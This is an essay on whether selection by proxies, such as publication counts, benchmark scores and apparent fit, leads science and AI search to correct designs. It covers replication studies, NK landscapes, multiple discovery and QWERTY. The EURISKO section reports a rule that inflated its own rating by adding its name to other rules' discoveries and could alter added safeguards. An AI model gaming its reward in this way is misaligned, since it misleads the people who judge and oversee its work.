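Gideoni and colleagues varied the advice given to ShinkaEvolve. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. One set of instructions gave the best known sum, suggested circles of different sizes and recommended suitable software. The other contained very little expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' earlier result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. This fits the view that knowledge matters, but six runs are too few to prove it, because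 a split this favourable would occur by chance one time in five even if the hints were useless.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives similar evidence from a scientific task. A hundred rounds of evolution alone raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The improvement was clearly larger when the system also researched the problem for ideas and had help turning them into working code. *The Little Scientist* (2026) points out a drawback of guidance: a program that reasons from each result must wait for it before choosing its next trial, whereas an evolutionary search can easily run many trials at once.

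Changing the problem had a much bigger effect than changing the search. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find the lowest possible value of a certain number. The best earlier value was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all reached 0.3482. This second gain was about twenty times the first, and it came from people who understood the mathematics well enough to see that the programs had been searching too small a space.

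## Whether selection rewards correct ideas or only apparent success

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that current theories predict well because scientists dropped theories that did not, so we don't need to suppose they are true to explain their success. He compared this to explaining why a mouse runs from a cat. Saint Augustine thought that the mouse runs because it perceives the cat as its enemy, which credits the mouse with a true belief. A Darwinist can explain the running without that belief, since mice that stayed put left few descendants.

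Realists accept that selection explains why the theories we hold are successful. Peter Lipton compared it to a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why the club is full of redheads, but explaining why a particular member has red hair requires something else, such as her genes. Psillos adds that past selection gives us no reason to expect a theory to pass its next test, whereas its truth would.

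Dennett's swindler sends half of a group of gamblers one prediction for a match and the other half the opposite prediction, then continues with only those who received the correct one. After five matches, the 50 remaining gamblers have seen only correct predictions. Selection completely explains this record, but half of them will receive a wrong prediction for the sixth match. A field whose theories had survived in this way would have an excellent record but no ability to predict anything new.

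Van Fraassen can answer that the surviving theories capture real regularities in nature. Such a theory will keep working as long as the regularity lasts, even if it is wrong about unobservable things such as electrons. That seems right, and it is enough for an engineer. However, scientists cannot see directly whether a theory captures a regularity or merely fits their existing results. The philosopher K. Brad Wray, who has done the most to develop van Fraassen's explanation, points out that scientists also set their own standards of success, so it is hardly surprising that their theories meet them. How much we can learn from a theory's survival therefore depends on those standards and on whether anyone tests the theory again with new data.

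### Laboratories that publish more

Campbell also warned, in 1976, that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) apply this warning and his theory of selection to research methods. They argue that if universities hire the people who publish most, methods that produce many papers will spread, even if no scientist ever cheats. The pressure to publish is real. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French national research centre in 2013 had an average of 22 publications, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

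Their model contains 100 laboratories. In each round, a laboratory may begin a study. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and represents how rigorous its methods are. Rigorous studies take longer, so the chance of starting one is

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e).

One in ten new hypotheses is true. If the hypothesis is true, the laboratory gets a positive result with probability W, which the model calls its power. If the hypothesis is false, the laboratory still gets a positive result with probability

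W ÷ [1 + (1 − W) × e].

In the model, journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At the end of each round, one laboratory closes and a new one opens. The new laboratory copies, with small random changes, the methods of whichever of ten randomly chosen laboratories has earned the most credit from its papers.

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. If power stays the same and nobody replicates anything, the formulas give these results for laboratories that make different amounts of effort:

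| Effort | False hypotheses that give a positive result | True findings per 1,000 rounds | False findings per 1,000 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 80 | 600 | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, a laboratory that makes the least possible effort publishes nearly nine times as many papers as one at the starting effort level of 75, so new laboratories copy it. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let statistical power change instead, the laboratories came to get a positive result for every hypothesis they tested, true or false. They call this second case unrealistic, but it is what the incentive to publish produces if nothing else limits it.

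The table also suggests why counting papers is a poor proxy. Lowering effort from 75 to 1 increases true findings by 60% but multiplies false ones by about 21. Selecting for the total number of findings therefore mostly increases the false ones.

Careless laboratories make more true discoveries in the model because it lets them cut their effort without losing statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that sloppy measurements would normally hide some true effects, but reply that researchers can keep finding effects by choosing their analysis after they have seen the data.

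Replication slows the decline in effort but does not stop it, even on generous terms. Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories publish every replication they attempted, for half the credit of a new result. The original laboratory gained an extra 10% of a result's value if a replication confirmed it, and lost 100 times the result's value if the replication failed. Replications rose from 1% of studies, about the rate in psychology, to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When Smaldino and McElreath fixed the rate at 25% or 50%, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

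To find out why, they ran a simpler simulation that compared laboratories with an effort of 75 to laboratories with an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average. But a few careless ones were lucky enough that nobody caught their mistakes, and these had the best records. Since each new laboratory copies the best of ten, the lucky few matter more than the average. The result depends on how heavily a field rewards its most successful laboratories and on how often laboratories check one another's work.

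Smaldino and McElreath's evidence about real research is weaker than their model. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in social and behavioural papers published from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 24%, and it did not improve over the period, although statisticians had been complaining about low power since 1962. This is good evidence that poor methods can survive criticism. But the lack of improvement in power does not show that researchers' effort is falling, as it does in the model.

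### When careful work pays

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed one assumption and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In the earlier model, scientists pick hypotheses blindly, as if from a bag. Stewart and Plotkin let laboratories use effort to choose better ones, by reading earlier work or developing theory. The chance that a laboratory's hypothesis is true is then

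[b₀ + b₁ × (e − 1)] ÷ e,

where b₀ is the chance with no effort and b₁ is the most that effort can achieve. If b₀ is 1% and b₁ is 25%, a laboratory with an effort of 1 picks a true hypothesis 1% of the time. With an effort of 2 it does so 13% of the time, and with an effort of 10 about 23%.

They found that effort collapsed when only 1% of hypotheses were true whatever the laboratories did. It also collapsed when every laboratory could, without any effort, choose from hypotheses of which 25% were true. But when laboratories had to work to raise the share of true hypotheses from 1% towards 25%, effort rose, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate that the field's techniques allowed.

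Free access to good hypotheses leads to bad science because a laboratory that has it loses nothing by reducing its effort. If good hypotheses take work to find, a laboratory that reduces its effort slightly will test more false ones. It is still careful enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less.

This depends on the model's assumption, which may not hold for real laboratories, that a single number, e, controls both how well a laboratory chooses its hypotheses and how strictly it tests them. If a laboratory could set the two separately, it would publish most by testing so loosely that every result came out positive, and then it would have no reason to choose well. The model also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody makes any effort. It is stable because a laboratory that is only slightly more careful than its rivals publishes less than they do. Replication could not move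 the field out of this state without theory, although with theory it often made the careful state easier to reach.

Still, Stewart and Plotkin identify a benefit of guided variation, which is that competition for papers can reward researchers whose knowledge helps them guess well. The two models differ on what competition does to a field, so it helps to look at how often published findings hold up.

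### Repeating published studies

The largest recent test comes from SCORE, a project funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It involved 865 researchers and a pool of 3,900 social science papers, according to The New York Times (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the replication results for 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The teams used new data, either by rerunning studies or by finding records that the original researchers had not used. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

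Replications produced a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of the 274 separate claims. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines and showed no clear trend from year to year.

These results are disappointing, but much better than the swindler's. If every original finding had been a fluke, only about 2.5% of replications should have been significant in the same direction. Nearly 10% of papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction, so chance and differences between the studies may account for more than 2.5%, but still for much less than 49%. Journals in these fields have therefore been selecting for real effects to some extent, while also publishing a good deal of error.

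The figure of one half is uncertain. The SCORE teams applied 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in a way that matters. For instance, the teams had to consider whether a replication of a 2009 study about President Obama should use Obama again or the current president. And because they chose only positive results to repeat, some shrinkage in the effects was inevitable. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. When the analysis combined each pair and corrected for likely bias in the original, between 59.2% and 81.3% of the pairs showed an effect, depending on the method.

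A replication rate also doesn't show how careful the researchers were. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, half of published findings are true when careful laboratories, with an effort of 75, test hypotheses of which one in 17 is true. The same share is true when careless laboratories, with an effort of 15, test hypotheses of which one in five is true. We can't distinguish these cases without knowing how many of the tested hypotheses were true, which nobody knows.

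*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the calculations in 64 articles from a leading psychology journal, using the original data. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. A finding that others cannot reproduce may well be true, but other researchers will find it hard to discover mistakes in it, so those mistakes can easily survive.

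### Scientists who copy the best-looking theory

The number of papers is a crude proxy, but scientists who ignore it and judge theories by the evidence can still go wrong. In the early twentieth century dozens of physicists reported detecting N-rays, a kind of radiation that does not exist. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who copy one another's theories, with no prestige or money involved.

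Each simulated world has between three and eight variables. Most of it is random noise, but in some regions the variables follow a pattern that a scientist can learn. Between 20 and 200 scientists carry out 2,500 experiments in total. A scientist's theory is a small neural network, a program that learns to reproduce data, with three to eight internal units that each pick up one regularity. The scientists exchange data, and those whose theories fit badly tend to copy units from colleagues' theories. A setting called success bias controls how strongly they prefer theories that fit the available data well. Because Louis and Dubova built the world, they could also test each theory on data from it that the scientists never saw.

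The scientists overestimated their theories even when they copied nobody, and the gap between apparent and actual success grew with the number of variables. Stronger success bias made the average theory look better (a correlation of r = 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one) but barely changed its actual success (r = −0.05). The worst quarter of theories improved (r = 0.36), while the best quarter got worse (r = −0.57). With strong success bias, the median error of the worst quarter was 114, compared with 168 in communities without it. For the best quarter, it was 88, compared with 68.

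One reason is lost diversity. When scientists had poor theories, they copied from the same few colleagues, so their predictions became much more alike. The typical distance between the predictions of scientists studying the same region was 20.7 when success bias was weak and 5.5 when it was strong. On a fitness landscape, they had gathered on one hill, which helps anyone who was in a valley but leaves few people to look for a higher hill.

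The other reason is overfitting, which happens when a theory matches accidents in the data along with the pattern. A simple example is the curves that pass through the same three measurements but predict different values for the fourth. Networks with more units overfitted more, which made them look better than they were. In communities with the largest networks, scientists with better theories were no more influential than the rest. Among communities with strong success bias, being better at telling good theories from bad improved the worst theories about twice as much as the best. Even the communities in this group that judged well had worse top theories than communities without success bias.

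Louis and Dubova then used a computer to search for the settings that made theories look most successful. The search arrived at strong success bias and the largest networks. The resulting communities appeared more successful than 81% of randomly chosen ones, but were actually more successful than only 32%.

How much this matters depends on whether a field needs theories that are good on average or a single excellent one. Doctors might gladly give up a brilliant treatment to get rid of several harmful ones. But inventors of aircraft needed only one design that flew, and the forecast about AI requires only that one group succeed. If the model is right, copying what looks best is a poor strategy for problems where one success is enough.

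The model has serious limits, and Louis and Dubova say that their results may not apply much to real science. Every scientist in a given run copies with the same strength, but a real field contains both followers and loners. Each simulated scientist also has only one theory and learns only by fitting numbers. Louis and Dubova report that influence in the tuned communities was about as unequal as citations in fields such as physics and genetics. This is weak support for the model, because older papers and larger fields would produce unequal citations anyway.

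A more important limitation is that the simulated scientists judge each theory on the same data they used to build it. Real scientists often make this mistake too, but they know how to avoid it, and a community that copied theories based on tests on new data might do much better.

### From phlogiston to oxygen

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes a model in which theories do face new tests. Simulated chemists compare two theories of burning. In the older theory, a burning substance gives off phlogiston and should lose weight. In the newer one, it takes in oxygen and should gain weight. Each chemist holds both theories, with a degree of support for each. When an observation arrives, the chemist scores both theories on how well they predicted it before adjusting them to fit, so a theory gets no credit for explaining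 a result afterwards.

In the first experiment, 16 chemists saw substances lose weight for 80 rounds and came to favour phlogiston. When the substances then began to gain weight, the chemists went through a period of uncertainty, rather like one of Kuhn's crises, before switching to oxygen. The support that phlogiston had built up earlier delayed the switch.

Another experiment gave four chemists full information about the change and 20 others only weak evidence of it. When the chemists told one another which theory they favoured, the 20 switched to oxygen. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 moved towards oxygen more slowly than chemists who shared nothing, although their predictions improved a little.

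Sharing verdicts spread the better theory in Hallgren and colleagues' model, while copying apparent success damaged the best theories in Louis and Dubova's. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but two differences probably matter. First, Hallgren and colleagues' chemists score theories on predictions made in advance, which makes overfitting less rewarding. Second, they choose between two theories supplied by the researchers, one of which is right, so they cannot miss a better theory by failing to look for it.

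Sharing verdicts is safe only if the people who share them have good evidence. In a third experiment, eight chemists measured only the gas that burning takes up, and eight measured only weight. The phlogiston and oxygen theories start with the same average prediction for gas, so the first group had almost no evidence for choosing between them, but it still came to favour phlogiston when the groups kept their verdicts private. When they shared verdicts, both groups chose oxygen, because the chemists who measured weight had evidence that distinguished the two theories.

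The history is also much simplified. Metals had always gained weight when they burned, but real chemists had to notice that this was important. Hallgren and colleagues accept that they have not shown keeping rival theories improves discovery, because their chemists cannot invent a theory, discard one or choose an experiment.

### EURISKO

An example from AI shows how selection can reward something that contributes nothing. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that searched for new ideas by applying rules of thumb, and could also create and alter the rules. Each rule had a rating, which rose when the rule helped to produce a valuable discovery. Lenat noticed that one new rule had quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. When he examined it, he found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list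 of discoverers.

Nobody had designed the rule to cheat. EURISKO produced many rules and kept the ones with high ratings, and cheating was an easy way to get a high rating. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguards he added. He eventually put some of the code where the rules could not alter it.

### When a proxy is good enough

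A proxy can be wrong in two quite different ways. It may simply be noisy, so that a design's score is its real quality plus luck. If quality and luck both follow a bell curve and are independent, then on average

real lead = apparent lead × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of luck),

where variance measures how widely each is spread. If the two variances are equal, half of a design's lead over the average is real. If luck has four times the variance, only a fifth is. The shrinking effects in the SCORE replications are probably partly due to this. Noise wastes effort, but it does not send the search in the wrong direction, since the designs with the highest scores are still better than average.

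Variants can exploit the other kind of error. A laboratory can publish more by testing less carefully, and a EURISKO rule could raise its rating by adding its name to a list. Stronger selection then makes things worse, because it spreads the variants that exploit the error. Averaging over more trials doesn't help. People have to change the test or, as Lenat did, put it out of the variants' reach.

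A successful flight is hard to fake. A gust of wind might carry a bad glider 80 feet, but it will not carry a bad aeroplane 24 miles, a distance the Wrights were flying by 1905. A test flight is also very close to what the inventors wanted, though a wing that works in level flight may fail in a steep dive. The Wrights' wind tunnel was only a proxy for flight, but they could check its results by flying a glider. Such checks matter because results from small tunnels misled designers into rejecting thick wings.

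Mathematicians can check a proof even more strictly. Its conclusion either follows from its assumptions or does not, and a computer can verify each step if the proof is written in a suitable language. The result doesn't depend on how lucky the author was or how many bad proofs came first. But checking a proof doesn't establish whether the theorem is worth proving or whether its formal statement means what the author intended. Anyone can check solutions to the circle-packing problems that researchers gave to AlphaEvolve and similar programs just as strictly, by confirming that the circles fit and adding up their radii.

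A theory has much weaker support if scientists judge it only on data they already have, because they can adjust it until it fits. Fresnel's theory of light faced a test more like a flight when Arago looked for the bright spot it predicted. He found the spot, which was good evidence that Fresnel's equations would go on working. The ether that the theory assumed is still on Laudan's list, because it turned out not to exist.

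AI researchers often select methods by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Other people can recompute the scores, but researchers can tune a method to the benchmark, and the reported gains of some methods shrank when others retested them. A high score is therefore better evidence that a method solves the benchmark problems than that it would solve new ones.

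## Whether a problem has one best design or many

Separate groups will not converge on the same design if many designs can pass the test, even if the test is perfect. On a fitness landscape, the question is how many peaks there are and how far apart they lie. In the late 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed a model in which both depend mainly on how much the parts of a design affect one another. Sociologists and economists have instead checked whether people who worked separately produced the same thing.

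### Kauffman's model

In Kauffman's NK model, a design has N parts and each part comes in two versions, so there are 2ᴺ possible designs. Each part's contribution to performance depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. Kauffman drew each contribution at random between 0 and 1. A design's height on the landscape is the average of its parts' contributions.

If K is 0, the parts do not affect one another. A builder can choose the better version of each part separately, so there is only one peak, and small steps lead to it from anywhere. According to *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020), the peak's height is about 0.66 however many parts there are. We should expect this, since the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two-thirds.

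If K is N − 1, every part affects every other, so changing one part gives the whole design a new random height. A design is a local peak if it is higher than its N neighbours. Each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1 in N + 1. The expected number of local peaks, which *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model* also derives, is therefore

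2ᴺ ÷ (N + 1).

Ten parts give 1,024 ÷ 11, or about 93 peaks, and twenty parts give nearly 50,000.

Climbs on this second landscape, where K = N − 1, are short. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N, because each improvement roughly halves the number of better designs left, as *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains. With K = 0, a builder who starts from a random design needs about N ÷ 2 steps to reach the top, because about half the parts are already right, as *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) notes. For a design with 1,000 parts, that is about 500 steps when K = 0 and perhaps ten when K = N − 1. The peaks of the second landscape also get lower as N grows, until they are hardly better than a design chosen at random.

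Most real problems presumably lie between these extremes. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) uses a landscape with N = 16 and K = 5, which has 296 peaks among its 65,536 designs. With K = 15, a landscape of that size would have about 3,855 peaks on average. At low values of K, some peaks are higher than the single peak at K = 0, so a little interaction can help. The highest peaks are also close together when K is small, so builders who finish on different ones may still have similar designs.

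The model explains how interaction produces peaks, but we cannot use it to work out how many peaks the problem of building an aeroplane has. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) reports that biologists who measured real landscapes found them smoother than fully random ones. It also shows that the number of peaks depends on both how many parts interact and which ones.

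### Getting stuck, and getting out

Take an aeroplane with three parts and K = 1. What the engine contributes depends on the propeller, what the propeller contributes depends on the landing gear, and what the landing gear contributes depends on the engine. A large propeller, for instance, hits the ground if the landing gear is short. Suppose the contributions, out of 10, are these:

| Engine | Propeller | Landing gear | Contributions | Average |
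|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Short | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Large | Small | Short | 4, 6, 5 | 5 |
| Small | Large | Short | 3, 0, 6 | 3 |
| Small | Small | Long | 6, 3, 3 | 4 |
| Large | Large | Short | 7, 0, 5 | 4 |
| Large | Small | Long | 4, 3, 8 | 5 |
| Small | Large | Long | 3, 9, 3 | 5 |
| Large | Large | Long | 7, 9, 8 | 8 |

The design with the small engine, small propeller and short landing gear scores 6. Changing any one part lowers the score to 5, 3 or 4, so a builder who starts there, changes one part at a time and accepts only improvements never reaches the design that scores 8.

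One way out is to change several parts at once. Here that means changing all three, because changing two gives only 4, 5 or 5. With three parts there are only seven combinations of changes to try, but with twenty there are more than a million, so a combination chosen at random is very unlikely to be the right one. An engineer who understands why the propeller needs longer landing gear can go straight to the right combination.

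Another way is recombination. Suppose one builder's machine has the large engine and large propeller on short landing gear, another's has the small engine and small propeller on long landing gear, and both score 4. If the first builder adopts the second's landing gear, the result scores 8. But a field that kept only its best machine would have discarded both in favour of the machine that scores 6.

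The field is also more likely to find the best design if several builders start from different designs. If each builder always makes the single change that helps most, four of the eight starting designs lead to the best design, which scores 8, and the other four lead to the one that scores 6. If three builders start at random, the chance that at least one finds the best design is 7 in 8. If all three start by copying the machine that scores 6, none of them will find it.

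The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) that people escape in much this way. In his account, a single brain learns by small adjustments and tends to get stuck, while a society searches from many starting points at once and recombines ideas through language. He based this on the difficulty of training artificial neural networks, so it is only a hypothesis about people.

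### How interaction slows improvement

Dependencies between parts can also slow a search that never gets permanently stuck. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. Each attempt picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and every part that depends on it. The new costs replace the old ones only if their total is lower.

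After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to (number of attempts)^(−α), where

α = 1 ÷ (γ × d).

Here d is the number of parts affected when one part is changed, including that part, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. The total number of parts does not affect α.

Suppose γ is 1. If changing a part affects only that part, d and α are both 1, and doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If changing a part affects three parts, d is 3 and α is 1/3, so doubling the attempts multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. Halving the cost then takes eight times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many.

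This is because when several parts must change together, their randomly drawn new costs must add up to less than the old ones. If a part costs 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a random new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If three such parts must change at once, the chance that their new costs total less than 0.3 is only 0.45%.

Real designs are less regular, and some parts are harder to improve than others. McNerney and colleagues therefore replace d with d*, the design complexity. A part can become cheaper when someone changes it or another part that affects it, and the easiest such change is the one that alters the fewest parts. The part whose easiest change alters the most parts eventually determines how fast the whole design improves, and d* is the number of parts that change alters. If there is one such bottleneck, cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. Two groups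 that improve the same design by the same method could then have very different costs at any given date.

In many industries, cost falls to about 80% of its earlier level each time total production doubles, which is close to the result for γ = 1 and d = 3. This agreement only weakly supports the model, because γ = 3 and d = 1 would give the same figure and γ is hard to measure separately. McNerney and colleagues also accept that an intelligent designer should do better than their random trials. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that such models leave out what engineers learn from science. The formula is therefore best read as describing how much dependence between parts slows improvement when designers do not understand that dependence.

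### Multiple discovery

If a problem has only one good solution, people who work on it separately should find the same one. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Standard examples of multiple discovery are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray).

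Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, later collected 264 cases and went further, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

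Merton (1963) was more careful about inevitability than his followers have sometimes been. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* says that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers a problem needs before a solution becomes likely.

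Some cases of convergence are very convincing. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) describes how two teams of physicists announced the same new particle, the J/psi meson, on 11 November 1974. Samuel Ting's team had fired protons at a target, while Burton Richter's had collided electrons with their antiparticles. The particle has only one mass, so two accurate experiments could hardly have disagreed about it.

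Mathematics also leaves little choice of design. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently defined what it means for a problem to be solvable by calculation. Church used a notation for functions, and Turing used an imaginary machine. The two definitions look very different, but exactly the same problems count as solvable under both.

### How common it is

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews more systematic attempts to count how often separate researchers make the same discovery, which a list of examples cannot show. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins. They found this was true of 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists suggests a similar figure,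 about 2.5% of projects. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

Important discoveries are more often made by more than one team. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

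Clancy works out what these rates imply if nobody makes a discovery at the first opportunity. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 3% a year it is 54%, and at 10% it is 12%. This assumes a constant annual chance, which may not hold. Still, it supports his view that if central discoveries were missed, others would probably make them later, but many minor discoveries would remain unmade.

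History provides rough tests of this. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides could hardly read one another's journals, and the titles of their papers grew less alike each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. These cases show that isolated communities choose different questions. The claim that research finds the correct design depends more on whether they would give different answers to the same question, and these cases are not evidence that they would.

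### Loose criteria, shared sources and luck

How many discoveries were made more than once depends on what counts as the same discovery. Kim and colleagues used patterns of citation to find pairs of physics papers that later researchers had used in similar ways, then read the 80 pairs with more than 300 citations. Only 34 were independent discoveries. In another 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, and the other 16 were not simultaneous discoveries at all. The conservation of energy, which often appears on lists of multiple discoveries, is also a doubtful example. Kuhn argued that its supposed discoverers had found different pieces of the idea, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) repeats the view that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation".

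Discoverers often share sources, too. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) counts the double helix as a multiple discovery because Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it in the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph that Gosling took under Franklin's supervision, so the two proposals were hardly independent. Shared sources weaken the inference that people who started from different ideas would have reached the same result. They do little harm to Merton's argument, since he thought discoveries become likely when the necessary knowledge has spread.

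Luck may also explain much of the pattern. The historian Derek Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded pickers, each of whom reaches for one apple at random. The number of hands that land on an apple follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare and independent events. The formula agrees closely with Merton's list:

| Independent discoverers | Discoveries expected by chance | Discoveries on Merton's list |
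|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | not listed |
| 1 | 368 | not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Simonton tested this idea on the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. According to his summary in *Abstracts 1-199*, the formula accounts for almost all the variation in both. He concluded that discoveries are improbable enough that a large share are never made, like the 368 apples that nobody touches. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he again found the most support for chance, followed by the idea that discoveries are "in the air" at certain times.

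The last row of the table fits badly, and Li and colleagues think this matters. In Merton's list and three other collections, including one they drew from 12,564 influential papers, they found that discoveries with many discoverers were much more common than the formula predicts. They still argue that discoveries are inevitable, because discoveries arise from the state of knowledge at the time. This does not follow from their data, because we would expect such a surplus if a few problems attract many researchers and most attract hardly any, as Clancy's evidence suggests.

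Simonton's result is also weaker evidence against a single destination than it first appears. A discovery that nobody makes today can still be made later. More importantly, the model assumes a fixed set of discoveries, each the same whoever makes it, so it describes whether people find a solution, not how many solutions exist. Counts of multiples, like lists of convergent evolution in animals, leave out different solutions to the same problem.

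### The QWERTY keyboard

Economists have looked for that missing evidence in cases where several designs worked and one took over. The most famous case comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why nearly all English-language typewriters had the same arrangement of letters, which dates from the 1870s. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the spread of touch typing locked the layout in. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited wartime US Navy trials in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within about ten days.

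The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy's trials were badly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who had the same amount of extra practice. On path dependence, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) separates the undisputed claim that the past influences the future from the controversial claim that people get locked in to choices that no longer make sense. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) surveys the dispute, in which Liebowitz and Margolis challenged David's whole approach as well as his history.

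According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a technology can persist unless the long-run gain from replacing it exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose retraining takes a typist 100 hours. If the new layout will save her 50 hours over her career, she is right to stay with the old one, even though she would have been better off learning the new one first. If it will save her 300 hours, she should switch, but only if her employers will supply the keyboard. They may refuse until enough other typists have switched, so everyone can remain with a layout that nearly everyone would be better off leaving.

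Experiments suggest that people often avoid getting locked in to an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried in 2009 to produce lasting lock-in of this kind in the laboratory and found no examples. But changing products in a laboratory game is far easier than retraining a country's typists, so the result is little evidence about cases where switching is hard. Better evidence is that hardly anyone changes the keyboard layout on their computer, though anyone can now do so for free. The gain is therefore probably small compared with the trouble of relearning.

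QWERTY was also chosen for a reason. The metal arms of early typewriters jammed if neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the layout was about as good a solution to this serious problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. The layout remained in use after the problem disappeared.

Even after the rebuttals, the QWERTY case shows that a whole industry can agree on a design for reasons that no longer apply, though not that a much better design lost. French typists use AZERTY and German typists use QWERTZ, and neither layout seems to hold anyone back. When many designs are about equally good, early events can decide which one people adopt, and people lose little as a result.

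### The light-water reactor

Most of the world's nuclear power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Others use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or use gas to carry heat away and graphite to slow the neutrons. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water had become dominant largely because of an early lead, although many people considered it inferior.

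The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and light water suited this. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. By then the government had also decided to build a civilian power station, and engineers adapted a naval design for it, although a power station does not need to be compact. Manufacturers then sold light-water reactors at fixed prices that lost them money, and the American government encouraged exports to Europe. By the time rival designs were ready, utilities and suppliers had much more experience with light water. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

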